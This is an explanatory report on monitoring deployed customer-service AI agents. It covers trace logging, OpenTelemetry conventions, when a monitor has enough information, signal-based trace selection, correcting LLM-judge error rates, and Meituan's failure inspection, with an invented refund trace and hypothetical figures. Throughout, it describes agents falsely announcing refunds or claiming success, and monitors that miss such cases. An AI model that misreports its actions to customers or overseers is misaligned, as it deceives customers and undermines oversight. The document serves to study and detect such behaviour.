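Most later questions depend on having each step of the run, with the tool, its arguments, its result and the time. This trace shows an invented run in which the payment tool was slow to respond:

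| Time | Step | Arguments or content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Message from customer | Asks for a refund on order 1182 because the kettle never arrived | |
| 10:02:14 | Look up order | Order 1182 | Customer C77, $40, shipped |
| 10:02:19 | Check identity | Customer C77 | Passed |
| 10:02:25 | Refund | Order 1182, $40 | No response after 8 seconds |
| 10:02:33 | Look up refund | Order 1182 | Refund R310, processed |
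| 10:02:36 | Message to customer | Says that the $40 refund has gone through | |

The shop can check all three of its rules on this trace. The agent checked C77's identity before refunding C77's order, a $40 refund needs no approval, and the agent announced the refund only after a tool had confirmed it. If the log had left out the refund lookup, the last recorded result would be a timeout, and the agent's truthful message would look false.

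The trace doesn't show what happened after the run. If the shop stores the refund number with the run, it can later find the payment in its database, along with any complaint about the order. It can then check, for example, whether the slow payment tool paid the customer twice.

The record of each run should also include the versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools. Suppose the shop lowered its approval limit from $150 to $100 on 1 December. An unapproved refund of $120 on 30 November complied with the policy at the time, but a check that uses only the current policy would count it as a violation.

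### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for records like these, so different monitoring tools can read them. The basic unit is the *span*, a record of one timed operation. A span for the whole run can contain smaller spans for each model call and tool call.

The project's *semantic conventions* standardise the names of operations and fields, such as "invoke_agent" for an agent's run and "execute_tool" for a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent's version, the conversation's identifier, the number of tokens used, the model requested and the model that produced the response. The two models can differ because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" may go to a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613". The list has no field for the version of the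 prompt or policy, so the shop would have to add its own.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*) reports that they had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*) wrote that everything in them was still labelled "Development", which means that names can change. For example, the name of one field for cached tokens contains "cache_creation" in an earlier version and "cache_write" in Holloran's guide. A dashboard that looked only for the old name would find no data after such a change.

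The conventions leave out the content of a run by default. Holloran explains that messages, system instructions and tool-call arguments are optional because they can contain personal information and may be too large for some storage systems. In the refund trace, the default would leave out the customer and order numbers. The shop could still see an identity check followed by a refund, but not whether both concerned the same customer.

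To produce records that use these names, someone has to attach logging to each agent framework, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing it.

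### When a monitor has enough information

A monitor can check only the events that its connectors expose. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, turns this into an exact condition. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of an agent's actions, obs(τ) the information that the monitor receives about τ, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it checks. The information is sufficient if, for every pair of histories that could occur in the deployment:

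obs(τ) = obs(τ′) → b(τ) = b(τ′)

For a monitor to classify every history correctly, any two histories that produce the same trace must have the same correct answer. The shop's trace without arguments fails this condition. A run in which the agent checks Ana's identity and refunds Ana produces the same trace as one in which it checks Ana's identity and refunds Ben. Only the first run complies with the identity rule, so no monitor could classify both correctly from that trace, however well written its rule.

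Ferrando built a system, AgenticRV, that collects events from several connectors and gives each monitor its own selection of them. In one experiment, an agent that responds to computer incidents needed approval for an incident before sending out a report on it. Approvals took place inside LangGraph, a framework for building agents, while reports went out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Seven scripted scenarios contained eight attempts to send a report, of which two were legitimate and six broke a rule about approval, destination or content.

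| Events given to the approval monitor | Forbidden reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| LangGraph and MCP, without incident identifiers | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifiers, the monitor let through a report on one incident based on the approval for another. With MCP events alone, it received no approvals, so it blocked both legitimate reports. The rule was the same in every case. Because the scenarios were scripted, the results show how missing information causes errors but not how often such errors would occur in practice.

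Leaving events out of the record can also change what a rule means. In another experiment, the agent needed an approval from within the last six recorded steps. If a company applied such a rule and then stopped recording routine lookups to save space, an old approval could fall within the last six recorded steps.

Different monitors need different information. Ferrando combined a monitor that tracked approvals but received no report text with one that read the reports but received no approvals. Six of the 34 tool calls were forbidden. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they stopped all six. The approval monitor therefore didn't need access to confidential text.

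### Families of live signals

No official standard lists the signals that a company should collect from a deployed agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort the results into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. They document problems and participants' requests for guidance that has yet to be written. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

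A practical list of signals for a customer-service agent would start with measures of the service and end with what happens days later. Any of these signals can also appear when the agent has done nothing wrong.

*Service measures* cover speed, errors and cost. The shop can calculate how long runs take from the start and end times of their spans, then report a figure such as the p95, the time within which 95% of runs finish. A rising p95 may mean the agent is taking unnecessary steps, but the p95 would also rise if a sale brought in more complicated orders.

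These measures are easy to get wrong. Suppose a model call fails after eight seconds and an automatic retry succeeds in two. The customer waits ten seconds, but a span around only the successful attempt records two. The span should cover every attempt, as Holloran explains. Cost comparisons can also go wrong, because OpenAI's count of input tokens includes those reused from a cache and Anthropic's does not. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI's raw count would be 10,000 and Anthropic's would be 1,000. The shop has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's count before comparing the two.

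*Execution signals* come from the sequence of tool calls. A detector can count calls that return an error or nothing useful, and can look for loops. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, look for three kinds of loop: the same call repeated with identical arguments, the same call with arguments that change systematically, and a repeating cycle of several tools. A loop suggests the agent is stuck, but it can also be sensible behaviour, as when an agent looks up a refund every ten seconds until the bank confirms it. An empty order lookup may mean only that the customer mistyped the number. In the refund trace, the timeout would count as a failed call even though the agent handled it well.

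*Conversation signals* come from the customer's own words. Chen and colleagues look for customers rephrasing or correcting something, conversations that make no progress, customers giving up, and expressions of thanks or success. They call rephrasing and correction "misalignment", by which they mean a misunderstanding between user and agent. Their detectors match lists of phrases, allowing for typos, and compare nearby messages for similar wording. Search engines have long used related clues, such as whether someone rewords a query. But a customer who writes "no, order 1183" may be correcting her own typo, one who stops replying may already have what she needed, and some people say thank you whether or not they got any help.

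*Environment limits* are problems in the surrounding systems, such as an outage, a rate limit or a conversation too long for the model to process. The shop can detect many of them from error messages in tool results. Chen and colleagues keep them separate because they don't reflect the quality of the agent's decisions. But the cause isn't always obvious. The order system may reject a call because holiday traffic has overloaded it, or because the agent has just called it 200 times.

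*Explicit feedback* includes ratings and written comments. The shop can summarise the ratings as the share that are positive. A low share may indicate poor service, but an impostor who fails the identity check may also leave a bad rating because the agent followed the rules.

The shop can measure *handoffs* to human staff by counting calls to its transfer tool. Frequent handoffs suggest that the agent can't handle many requests, unless the shop's policy sends those requests to a person. A low rate can also be a bad sign, because the agent may be ignoring customers who ask for a human. The shop can detect this by checking what share of requests for a human led to a transfer.

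*Delayed outcomes* include reopened tickets, disputed payments and further messages about the same order. The shop can match these to the original run by order number and count those that occur within, say, seven days. A reopened ticket suggests the agent didn't solve the problem, although some customers reuse an old ticket to ask about something new. Until the seven days are over, a run without a reopened ticket is undecided.

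### The Signals study

These signals can have innocent causes, so they are better suited to choosing which traces people should read than to scoring the agent. Chen and colleagues tested this use. Their detectors use fixed rules instead of a language model, so a company could run them on every trace at little cost.

The traces came from earlier runs of many agents on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers. Chen and colleagues selected 100 traces at random, 100 from conversations with at least ten customer messages, and 100 by a score that combined the conversation and execution signals but left out environment limits. Three experts labelled all 300 traces in shuffled order, without knowing how each had been selected. A trace counted as "informative" if a majority of the experts judged that it contained enough evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible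 idea about how to improve the agent.

| Share of traces judged informative | Random | Long conversations | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 traces | 54% | 74% | 82% |
| Runs that failed the task | 76% of 37 | 84% of 70 | 96% of 52 |
| Runs that completed the task | 41% of 63 | 50% of 30 | 67% of 48 |
| Adjusted to the random sample's mix of failures and successes | 54% | 63% | 78% |

The signals clearly did better than random selection (p < 0.001). A developer using them would read about 1.2 traces to find an informative one, compared with about 1.9 when choosing at random. Their eight-point lead over selecting long conversations could be due to chance (p = 0.232), so a team that already reads its longest conversations can't count on a large improvement.

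There is some evidence, however, that the signals find different traces from those found by choosing long conversations. The long conversations were mostly failures, which are usually informative anyway. After adjusting for this, the signals' lead grew to 15 points, although that figure depends heavily on just 48 and 30 successful runs. The signals also made more difference on the retail tasks, where 78% of the traces they selected were informative, compared with 66% of long conversations and 35% of traces chosen at random. On the airline tasks, at least 86% of the selected traces were informative with every method.

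The three experts often disagreed about which traces were informative. Individually, they labelled between 57% and 74% of traces as informative. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.477, which Chen and colleagues describe as moderate. They agreed much more about the main reason (0.829) on the 130 traces that all three considered informative. Other experts might have produced quite different percentages, but these three didn't know how each trace had been selected, so their disagreement is unlikely to explain the gap between traces selected by signals and those selected at random.

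The simulated customers are a larger concern for the conversation signals, because real customers may leave without a word, lose their temper or express thanks in ways that a simulation seldom reproduces. The study also provides little evidence on whether signals can find examples of good work, because only two of the 82 informative traces in the signal sample showed success.

Chen and colleagues stress that the signals are not quality scores. Of the traces selected by signals, 52% had failed their task, compared with 37% of the random sample. Using the 52% figure as the agent's overall failure rate would overestimate it. Estimating that rate requires a random sample or a correction for how the traces were chosen.

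The detectors also can't detect a fluent wrong answer or a breach of a company's own policy. Suppose a fraudster asks for someone else's refund and the agent pays at once without checking his identity. There are no failed calls, loops or complaints, and the fraudster says thank you, so the only signal would be satisfaction. The shop therefore also needs to check every trace against its identity rule.

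### What the signals miss

Even complete logs may not show who deserved a refund. If the agent refuses two customers who say their parcels never arrived, and only one is telling the truth, the two traces could look the same. If they do, no check on the traces alone can distinguish the two cases, by Ferrando's condition. A courier's investigation might reveal who was telling the truth weeks later, if the shop can link the result to the run.

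Ratings have a different problem, because customers choose whether to give them. Suppose 9,000 of the shop's customers are satisfied and 1,000 are not. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop receives 180 positive ratings and 200 negative ones. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of customers are satisfied. If the shop then makes its rating button easier to find, and 4% of satisfied customers use it while the dissatisfied rate stays at 20%, the positive share rises to 64% without any improvement in the service.

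More ratings wouldn't correct this error if the same kinds of people left them. The shop could send a survey to a random sample of customers, though some would not reply. Negative ratings are still useful for finding traces to read, particularly when they come with a comment. Rao and colleagues suggest that research on how people interact with deployed systems may be relatively underdeveloped, since it made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the literature.

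Missing logs can make an agent look better or worse than it is. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) warns that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the shop's connector to the refund tool fails, the traces contain no refunds and the identity rule finds no violations. If the connector to the identity tool fails instead, the rule flags every refund. The shop can look for gaps by comparing its traces with its payment records. If the payment records contain 400 refunds for a day and the traces contain 360, the rule has not checked 10% of them.

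Privacy also limits logging, because detailed logs can expose information that nobody meant to record. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in its launch command. The logging software copied the whole command into every span and sent it to the bank's monitoring supplier. Kröhling works for a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, but the case shows why teams remove sensitive data from their logs.

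How the shop removes personal data determines which rules it can still check. If it replaces every customer's name with "customer", it can no longer tell whether the agent refunded the person whose identity it had checked. If it gives each customer a consistent code, such as C77, it can still tell. Codes don't guarantee anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite research on how timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its users, so the shop should also restrict who can read the logs.

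Some customers may refuse logging, which changes the population that the shop observes. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 customers refuse, and many of them shop without an account, which makes their identity harder to check. The agent breaks the identity rule in 16 of the 8,000 logged runs and 16 of the 2,000 unlogged runs. The shop would report a violation rate of 0.2%, and reading more of the logged traces wouldn't reveal that the true rate is 32 out of 10,000, or 0.32%.

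The shop could apply the rule during the run, then keep only the verdict and delete the conversation. This would let it count violations in these customers' conversations without storing what they wrote, provided that the law and its promises to them allow it. It could not check later whether the verdicts were right.

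## Estimating how often a deployed agent breaks its specification

The shop's honest-reporting rule forbids the agent from telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. The shop has no list of right answers for the live agent's runs, and there are far more runs than its staff can read. To estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, the shop can use a reference-free judge to check each trace against the policy, ask people to review some of the verdicts, and correct the judge's count for the errors they find.

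### Choosing and sampling the runs

A shop that wants to know how often its agent falsely announces a refund first has to decide which runs to count. Suppose a refund failed or was still pending in 600 of 10,000 runs, and the agent announced that it had gone through in 90 of those 600. The violation rate is 0.9% of all runs, but 15% of the runs in which a false announcement was possible. The first rate shows how often the problem affects customers overall, and the second shows how often the agent makes a false announcement when a refund has not gone through.

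*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Pinterest. The company measures the share of views that went to content breaking its policies, rather than the share of posts that broke them, because a post may have no viewers or a million.

A random sample is the simplest basis for an estimate, but if 1% of runs break the specification, 1,000 random runs contain only about ten violations. Selecting traces by their signals can find more. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends keeping some random traces in every batch so that reviewers can also find failures that the current signals don't describe.

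Targeted selection distorts the estimated rate unless the shop corrects for it. If the shop reviews one in ten risky runs and one in a hundred ordinary ones, each violation found in a risky run should count as 10 and each one in an ordinary run as 100. Pinterest makes this kind of correction every day. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from a safety model, and Pinterest weights each result by the inverse of that chance. It never uses the risk score to decide whether a post is a violation. It also adds a small constant to every score so that every post has some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for posts that could never be selected.

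The score used to select outputs for checking doesn't have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's outputs by the model's own confidence and notes that the estimate is valid because people check a random sample within each group. A poor score makes such an estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of violations (its *sensitivity*) and clears 97% of good runs (its *specificity*). If the true violation rate is 1%, its verdicts on 10,000 runs would be:

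| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.87% of runs, almost four times the true rate of violations. Only 90 of the 387 flags are correct, so its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 23%. In a test suite where half the runs were violations, the same judge would have a precision of 97%. Precision is lower on live runs because good runs outnumber violations by 99 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags.

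*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not corroborate 94% of them. The team rewrote many of its rubrics to reserve a "fail" for clear cases. For most types of failure, it also began running the judge several times and flagging a case only if every run failed it. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, precision rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002 flags) to 49% (43 of 88).

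The stricter judges also caught every case in a separate set of 570 severe failures, but the team had built that set from unmistakable violations. The change clearly improved the list of cases that analysts read. However, these results provide little evidence about how many ordinary violations the judges miss, which the shop would need to know to estimate a violation rate.

Precision can also mislead when it is compared across populations with different violation rates. For *PROBE* (2026), two people labelled 207 checks of agents against four policies and found violations in 42, or 20%. The judge flagged 159 of the 207 and caught 90% of the violations with a precision of 24%, almost the same figures as the shop's invented judge. But a flag from this judge raised the chance of a violation only from 20% to 24%, while a flag from the shop's judge raises it from 1% to 23%.

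False claims of success may be especially hard for judges to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on τ²-bench by letting each method flag 10% of the runs. The strongest judge found 13% of the false successes, barely better than the 10% expected from random selection. A small classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, although half of its flags were wrong. The classifier needs labelled examples for training, which the shop may not have yet. These results are another reason to split the honest-reporting check between a judge and code.

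### Correcting the count

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can work backwards from the flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true violation rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, which is one minus its specificity. The share of runs that the judge flags, p, includes both real violations and false alarms:

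p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the shop, this is (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), which recovers the true rate of 1%.

The result depends heavily on f. Suppose the judge clears only 96% of good runs, but the shop believes it clears 97%. The judge now flags 4.86% of runs, and the formula gives (0.0486 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 2.1%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity has more than doubled the estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations suggesting psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

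The shop can learn f only by having people review runs, so f has a margin of error too. Lee and colleagues include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of runs the judge has scored, m₀ is the number of good runs that people have labelled, and m₁ is the number of violations they have labelled. When violations are rare, the middle term is usually the largest. With 200 labelled good runs, that term alone gives the shop's 1% estimate a 95% margin of about ±2.7 points.

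*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity on one set of film recommendations from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Resampling, which Indeed uses for suite scores, can include all this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and repeated its calculation 10,000 times. Each repetition drew a new random sample of the papers, drew values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity that were plausible given 164 labelled pairs, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

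*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's flag rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People review a random sample of the runs, and the shop subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its flag rate across all runs. Suppose the judge flags 3.87% of all runs. In the reviewed sample, it flags 4.1%, while people find violations in 1.1%. The judge's rate in the sample is 3.0 percentage points too high, so the estimated violation rate is 3.87% − 3.0%, or 0.87%.

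A refinement called PPI++ starts from the 1.1% that people found and adjusts it only partly towards the judge:

estimate = 1.1% + λ(3.87% − 4.1%)

The number λ reflects how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. It is about 0.23 for this judge, which gives an estimate of 1.05%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled runs are a random sample. Its formulas also show whether the judge is worth using. The table applies them to the shop's judge, assuming that people review 2,000 runs and the judge has scored so many that its overall count is exact. The last row uses the standard formula for a sample drawn from two groups.

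| Method | Standard error on a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| Count violations in 2,000 random runs, without the judge | 0.22 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.44 points |
| PPI | 0.39 points |
| PPI++ | 0.20 points |
| Review 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged runs, then weight | 0.11 points |

With this judge, two of the corrections are worse than counting only what people found, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra runs remove. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

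The method in the last row of the table gives the best result, because it uses the judge to select runs for people to read, and people decide which of those runs are violations.

### Weighting the reviewed runs

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 runs in a month and the judge flags 2,000 of them. Staff review 200 flagged runs and find 40 violations, then review 400 unflagged runs and find two. Each group has to count according to its size:

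| | Runs | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 400 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 490 |
| All | 100,000 | 600 | 42 (7%) | 890 |

The weighted estimate is 890 out of 100,000 runs, or 0.89%. The raw rate among the reviewed runs is 42 out of 600, or 7%, which is nearly eight times too high because a third of the reviews went to the 2% of runs that the judge flagged as suspicious.

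The estimate depends mainly on the two violations in the unflagged sample, because each represents 245 unflagged runs, while each violation in the flagged sample represents ten flagged runs. If staff had found one unflagged violation instead of two, the estimate would have been 0.65%, and with three it would have been 1.14%. The unflagged sample contributes about 97% of the estimate's variance. Two violations in a sample of 400 are compatible with anything from about 60 to 1,750 violations among all the unflagged runs, so the overall rate could plausibly lie between 0.5% and 2.2%.

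Reviewing more flagged runs would hardly narrow this range. Ruling out unflagged runs that cannot contain a violation would help more than reviewing more of them. Suppose the shop uses code to find that in 80,000 unflagged runs the refund had succeeded before the agent sent its first message. These runs cannot contain a false announcement, so staff can choose all 400 runs they review from the other 18,000. Each violation they find then represents 45 runs instead of 245. If there really are 490 unflagged violations, staff should find about 11, and the standard error of the estimate for unflagged runs falls from about 350 to about 150.

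Dividing the runs further can help if the judge is more reliable on some kinds of run than on others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends assigning fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well, and finds the greatest savings when the judge's reliability varies widely.

Even a well-designed review may find few violations. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), reviewers aimed to examine 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, because a random sample would have contained very few real problems. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their sensitivity estimates had wide margins of error.

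The unflagged sample is still essential, because it can reveal a judge that misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A test system generated the conversations, and an automated gate decided which ones had failed. In one batch of 100, the gate flagged none, while people who read them all confirmed 23 defects.

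If a gate never flags a certain kind of defect, no formula can correct its count of that defect. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate for that defect are both zero, so the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes zero divided by zero.

The model behind the judge had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned order confirmations or cart contents. But its rubric only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The judge's scores didn't affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed assertion. The shop could make the same mistake by asking a judge for a general quality score and assuming that a false refund message would lower it.

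### Validating the judge on live traffic

A judge's precision can be much lower in production than on the suite, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because violations are rarer in production. In the shop's example, it falls from 97% to 23%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after this change because it uses error rates measured separately on violations and on good runs. PPI fails because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labelled sample as in the traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen when the labelled set comes from somewhere other than that traffic.

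However, the judge's error rates often change too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on violations, such as breaches of confidentiality, with human labels on three sets of records from agents with long-term memory. The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the acceptable records in a set based on Enron emails, but about 29% in a synthetic set about a registrar's office, where it often mistook normal professional work for a violation. Anyone who validated the judge on the first set and then used it on the second would have reported far too many violations.

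Live runs could differ from the shop's suite in similar ways. Real customers write shorter messages, change the subject and mix several orders in one conversation. If each conversation in the suite is about only one refund, the shop can't use it to measure how often the judge confuses two refunds.

Pinterest deals with this by having people label a random part of the same live sample that produces its daily estimate, using the same selection weights. Dobi and colleagues warn that a convenient set of labelled examples can give the wrong error rates if the judge finds widely viewed or risky content harder to assess. They normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The shop's false-alarm rate of 3% is more than three quarters of its measured rate of 3.87%, so it should always apply the correction.

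A new version of the agent is another reason to revalidate the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a judge's accuracy can change even when users' requests stay the same, because the new version may write in a different style or at greater length. It recommends using fresh labels to check whether the calibrated judge's average error is still zero, and recalibrating the judge or withholding the estimate if it isn't.

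Comparisons between versions are safest when the judge makes errors at the same rate on both. Suppose the old version breaks the honest-reporting rule in 2% of runs and the new one in 1%. The shop's usual judge would flag 4.74% of the old version's runs and 3.87% of the new version's, so the new version would correctly look better. But if the new version writes longer messages and the judge clears only 96% of its good runs, the judge would flag 4.86% of its runs, and the new version would wrongly look slightly worse than the old one.

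*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that a larger sample reduces random error but does not reduce the judge's systematic errors, whether the judge scores test runs or live traffic in an A/B test.

Reusing one correction for both versions can even reverse the result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction, s − f, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. For one judge, it was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying one model's calibration to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with its margin of error, before relying on a corrected comparison.

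### How Meituan confirms live failures

Meituan has an outside language model inspect conversations, a method that relies on confirming individual failures instead of correcting a judge's count. According to Jiang and colleagues, each inspection starts with a fixed set of conversations and fixed evidence for each one: the dialogue, tool calls and results, the state of the order, and the policy in force at the time.

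The system hides labels from the judge that could influence its verdict, including the model version, earlier quality scores and the experiment the conversation belonged to. If the judge were shown that a conversation came from a version with a bad record, it might mark the conversation as a failure for that reason. The system keeps the labels for later audits.

A screening model then gives each conversation a suspicion score, which is used to rank the conversations, not to decide whether any of them failed. The model also records whether a defect is visible, the evidence for it, and how much the verdict would depend on information missing from the log. A low rating or a request for a human may raise the score, but neither is enough to admit a conversation to the next stage with high confidence.

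Because the full analysis is expensive, Meituan selects cases for it from three strata:

- The *high-confidence* stratum contains the most suspicious cases with strong evidence, and yields the most failures.
- The *boundary* stratum is a sample of cases near the screening threshold, where the screener is least certain.
- The *exploration* stratum is a sample of low-scoring or rare cases, which may contain kinds of failure that the screener has not learned to recognise.

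An analyst model examines each selected case, working out what the customer wanted, what the agent did and promised, and whether this broke a rule. It has to link every conclusion to evidence. A separate reviewer model then challenges the analysis. The case ends with one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bad | The reviewer confirmed a failure, and the case passed a final check that the evidence was complete |
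| Expected | The reviewer found that the agent had behaved correctly |
| Inconclusive | The evidence did not settle the question |
| Fail | The review itself or its infrastructure broke down |

Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why screening and confirmation need to be separate. In one, a frustrated customer asked about money owed for a cancelled order. The agent never gave the refund's status, and the system showed a card for an order from a different merchant. This looked like a failure, but the tool that identifies the order had returned nothing, so the policy allowed the agent only to ask the customer to choose an order. The first review rejected the analysis, and the second accepted a revised version that found the behaviour correct. The inspection took 26 minutes.

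In the second conversation, the customer said that the agent had the wrong order and named the right merchant. The agent acknowledged this, but the next card still showed the old order. The customer confirmed it and ended up with a human agent, although no one had checked the order she meant. The reviewer confirmed a failure, but the tool had kept returning the old order, so the model may not have been the only cause.

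A separate *attribution* step decides what caused each confirmed failure:

| Cause | Example of evidence | What Meituan does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | Uses the case to train the model |
| Policy or prompt | The instructions are wrong or ambiguous | Rewrites them |
| Tool or surrounding software | A request went to the wrong place or had the wrong format | Repairs the software |
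| Judge | The evidence does not support the verdict | Recalibrates the judge and discards the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout or a failed write to a database | Restores the service and assigns no quality label |

Where possible, Meituan replays the case, changing the model, the policy or the tools one at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it records several causes or "unknown". This keeps Meituan from training the model to compensate for a broken tool. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate the attributions are.

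### Why Meituan's live rate is a lower bound

Meituan calculates its live failure rate by dividing confirmed failures by all conversations in the period, including those that nobody analysed in full. Suppose the shop did the same with 10,000 runs and selected 500 for analysis. If 60 were bad, 380 were as expected, 45 were inconclusive and the review failed for 15, the rate would be 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%.

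If all 60 confirmations are correct, the true rate is at least 0.6%. It may be higher, because the 9,500 other runs and the 60 without a clear verdict could contain more violations. Mistaken confirmations, however, can make 0.6% an overestimate. If 20 of the confirmations were wrong and the remaining runs contained only five violations, the true rate would be 0.45%.

The rate can also change while the agent stays the same. If the shop analysed 1,000 runs the next week and confirmed 90 violations, the rate would rise to 0.9%, perhaps only because reviewers had read twice as many runs. Shifts in traffic can also change the rate. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the live rate only for monitoring and compare versions on the fixed offline set.

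Meituan could estimate the true rate from its strata by selecting cases at random within each one, recording the chance of selection and weighting the results. Its published rate is based on a total of the confirmed cases. For the shop, such a total would show that a problem exists, but not how many customers it affects.

### Meituan's offline and online results

Each version of the in-house model talks to a simulated customer in each of the fixed set's 559 cases. Code and rules check whether it passed, and the inspection then checks the whole conversation for failures. Online, Meituan divided customers between the in-house model and GPT-5.4, the model it wanted to replace, and compared each model's share of four- and five-star ratings.

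| Version | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures offline | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | +1.73 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | |

The last version had fewer than half as many confirmed failures as GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for the offline figures, but a 95% interval for the last version's 1.97% (11 of 559 cases) runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%. V1 to V4 differ by only a few cases, which could easily be due to chance. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

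The offline rate is also a lower bound, since the screener can miss failures in simulated conversations. Comparing versions of the agent is fair if the screener misses about the same share of failures in each. If training has made the remaining failures harder to notice, the measured rate will fall more than the true rate. Jiang and colleagues have not yet checked the measured rate against human labels in the languages the agent uses.

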